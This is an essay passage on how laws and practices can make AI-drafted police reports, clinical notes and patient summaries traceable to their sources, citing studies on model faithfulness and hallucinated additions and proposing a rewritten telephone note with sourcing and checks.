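California enacted its law, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and its text is available as *California SB 524* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Utah had already passed its own law, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025).

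| | California | Utah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 7 May 2025 |
| Notice to the reader | Report must disclose AI use and name the program | Report must disclose AI use |
| Officer's confirmation | Reviewed the report, and its facts are true and correct | Read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
| First AI draft | Agency must keep it as long as the report | No requirement |
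| Record of who used AI and which footage | Agency must keep it as long as the report | No requirement |

When California passed its law, EFF noted that Axon would have to change Draft One or officers would have to save the drafts themselves. The law also says that a draft isn't an officer's statement, which addresses one worry about keeping drafts, that lawyers might treat a model's mistake as the officer's own words.

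Utah's law gives readers a warning but no way to follow up on it. In 2026 Utah legislators considered S.B. 205, a bill to amend the law. The published version kept the law's disclaimer and certification and added a provision about software settings that employees can bypass.

California's approach is better, but it has gaps. The law requires agencies to identify the footage behind a report, but not to keep that footage for as long as they keep the report. If the footage is gone, a reader can still use the saved draft to see which words the software wrote, but can't check whether they were true. Draft One also doesn't store the extra details that officers type or dictate before it writes the draft. A sentence in the first draft could therefore come from the recording or the officer's notes, or the software could have made it up, and a reader couldn't tell which from the saved draft alone.

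### Keeping the source

Intelligence analysts face a similar problem with telephone conversations, which disappear unless someone makes a record. ICD 206 requires the agency to keep a record of such a source for at least a year, much longer than most scribes' recordings are kept.

Keeping recordings of every consultation for a year would expose a lot of private conversation. A surgery could instead keep only the audio that supports the lines of the note most likely to change treatment, such as allergies, drug doses and test results. For the invented call, that might be 20 seconds. Short clips can't show what a note left out, so the signer would have to check for omissions before deleting the rest.

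### Trial summaries for three kinds of reader

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested whether models write faithfully for readers with different needs. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 completed clinical trials for clinicians, for patients and for payers (the insurers and public bodies that decide which treatments to cover). This produced 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. The models had to use only the trial record and acknowledge missing data.

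Williams then repeated the exercise with ten related research abstracts added to each prompt as background. An entailment model scored every sentence against the trial record. The share of sentences it rated as supported was 1.3 percentage points higher with the abstracts (p < 0.0001).

That gain, one extra supported sentence in every 77, is too small to matter in practice. If each summary has eight sentences, about one summary in ten would gain a single supported sentence. The result is statistically significant because 1,800 pairs of summaries can reveal even a tiny difference.

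The higher entailment scores of the summaries written with added abstracts may not mean that those summaries are more faithful. Nobody rated them for faithfulness, but one person rated 51 of the original summaries on six aspects of it, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The originals did worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55. Entailment scores barely correlated with these ratings (−0.058), so a higher score doesn't show that a summary has fewer unsupported claims.

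Williams suggests that a plausible invention can score well because it doesn't contradict the record. A more likely explanation may be that the model compared each sentence with a whole trial record at once, which entailment models have done badly before.

The ratings differed little between audiences, although summaries for patients were rated slightly worse for unsupported claims. Williams attributes this difference to the extra paraphrasing and inference that plain language requires. Patients are also the readers least able to spot unsupported claims. The trial registry is public, so a clinician or payer could look up a doubtful figure, but few patients could interpret its entries.

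### Whether to allow correct additions

Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues (2025), in *What’s Going On With Me*, looked more closely at what models add for patients. They wrote three fictional hospital discharge letters, on high blood pressure, diabetes and diabetic kidney disease. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote five patient letters from each, and two clinicians rated the 860 sentences in the resulting 15 letters.

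GPT-4 had added the information in 207 of those sentences, or 24.1%. The clinicians' ratings allow a comparison between the additions and the rest:

| Sentences rated as correct or incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Share incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added by GPT-4 | 182 | 22 | 10.8% |
| All others | 574 | 9 | 1.5% |

The argument for allowing additions is that patients would not understand the letters without them. Hospitals write discharge letters for other doctors, and 60% of the sentences in the originals contained medical terms. The originals explained none of these terms, while the new letters explained about 92% of theirs. One added that a kidney biopsy means taking a small sample of tissue to examine under a microscope. A checker that removed this sentence would make the letter more faithful to the original but less useful to the patient. Patients who don't understand a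 letter may also fail to follow its advice, which could do more harm than an occasional mistake.

The average letter had about 14 added sentences, of which one or two were wrong, and the patient couldn't tell which. An added sentence was about seven times as likely to be wrong as any other sentence, but it had the same authority because everything in the letter seemed to come from the hospital. Even with these additions, most of the letters on a given condition left out 11 of the 72 points that the clinicians considered important for safety, and six of those concerned preventing complications.

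Listeners to AI-made podcasts face a milder version of the problem. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) describes a generated podcast about a 2017 research paper. The podcast mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy, which was true but couldn't have come from the paper, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet. Someone who had only heard the podcast might not know which parts came from the paper and which had been added.

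The best rule probably depends on the kind of addition. A description of a biopsy is the same for every patient, so a specialist can approve the wording once and the hospital can reuse it under the heading "General information". Only the record can establish a particular patient's results, treatment or history, so a model shouldn't add statements about them, even if they are likely to be correct. The two kinds of addition can overlap. One original letter reported that an ultrasound of the pancreas showed no sign of a mass, and GPT-4 told the patient that the pancreas had no issues. That sentence looks like a plain-language explanation, but it makes a broader claim about the patient.

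The hospital doctor reading the telephone note doesn't need medical terms explained, so the case for additions is much weaker there.

### Readers have always trusted reports they could not check

One could object that these requirements hold AI to a standard people have never met. Family doctors have always relied on discharge letters, and prosecutors on police reports, without checking most of their contents. Human authors also make mistakes. In the AI company Suki's study of clinical notes, reviewers found hallucinations in 20% of the notes written by physicians and 31% of those written by the AI scribe.

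The objection is right that how much care a text needs shouldn't depend on who or what wrote it. A doctor who writes "no allergies" without asking creates the same danger as an AI scribe that makes up the answer. Marking unknowns and naming sources would improve both notes.

Before AI drafts, readers of a medical note relied on an author who had been present. A doctor who couldn't hear a patient's answer would know that, and would be unlikely to make up an aspirin allergy. A later reader could also call the doctor and ask. With an AI draft, a sentence can enter the record without anyone having heard, seen or believed it. Careful review by the signer would remove most of this difference, but the evidence suggests signers miss a good share of errors. One AI product can also repeat the same kind of mistake across thousands of notes, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes.

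Trust in human reports wasn't unconditional either, as the American intelligence rules show.

### The telephone note, rewritten

Suppose the call took place on 4 March 2026. A note for the hospital doctor could read:

| Heading | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Allergies | Not known. The doctor asked, but the patient's answer is inaudible. |
| ECG | Not done by the end of the call. The doctor said, "I'll arrange an ECG." |
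| Symptoms | Chest tightness since 3 March 2026, as reported by the patient. |
| Advice | The doctor told the patient to call an ambulance if the pain spread to the arm. |
| Diagnosis | None stated. |
| Source | Drafted by AI from a recording of a telephone call on 4 March 2026. No physical examination. |
| Check | Dr Shah replayed the passages on allergies, the ECG and the advice on 4 March 2026. |
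| Recording | The surgery will keep those passages until 4 March 2027. |

The scribe's three lines had 10 words, and this note has 106. At an ordinary reading speed, the hospital doctor needs about 25 seconds longer to read it. That is not long for one note, but a patient's record may contain hundreds, and important lines are easier to miss in a longer record.

A shorter note can provide much of the benefit. "Chest tightness since 3 March 2026. Allergies not known. ECG to be arranged. Told to call an ambulance if pain spreads to arm" has only 23 words and avoids all three of the original faults. The other 83 words matter when the hospital doctor doubts a line or wants to know whom to ask. They could go below the short version, where a doctor in a hurry can ignore them. The intelligence directives contain similar compromises. Under ICD 203, the main message should come first, and under ICD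 206, analysts should avoid exhaustive lists of sources.

Most of the extra work falls on the doctor who signs the note. If replaying the three passages takes one to two minutes, a doctor with 30 calls a day would spend 30 to 60 minutes on checks, which could cancel out the time the scribe saves. A surgery could limit full checks to notes that record a new allergy, a change of medication or a symptom as serious as chest pain.

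Urgent notes need another exception. ICD 206 lets agencies issue an urgent report without its full sourcing, provided they reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. A surgery could likewise release a note at once, marked "not yet checked against the recording", but a doctor treating chest pain that night would need the corrected version within hours.
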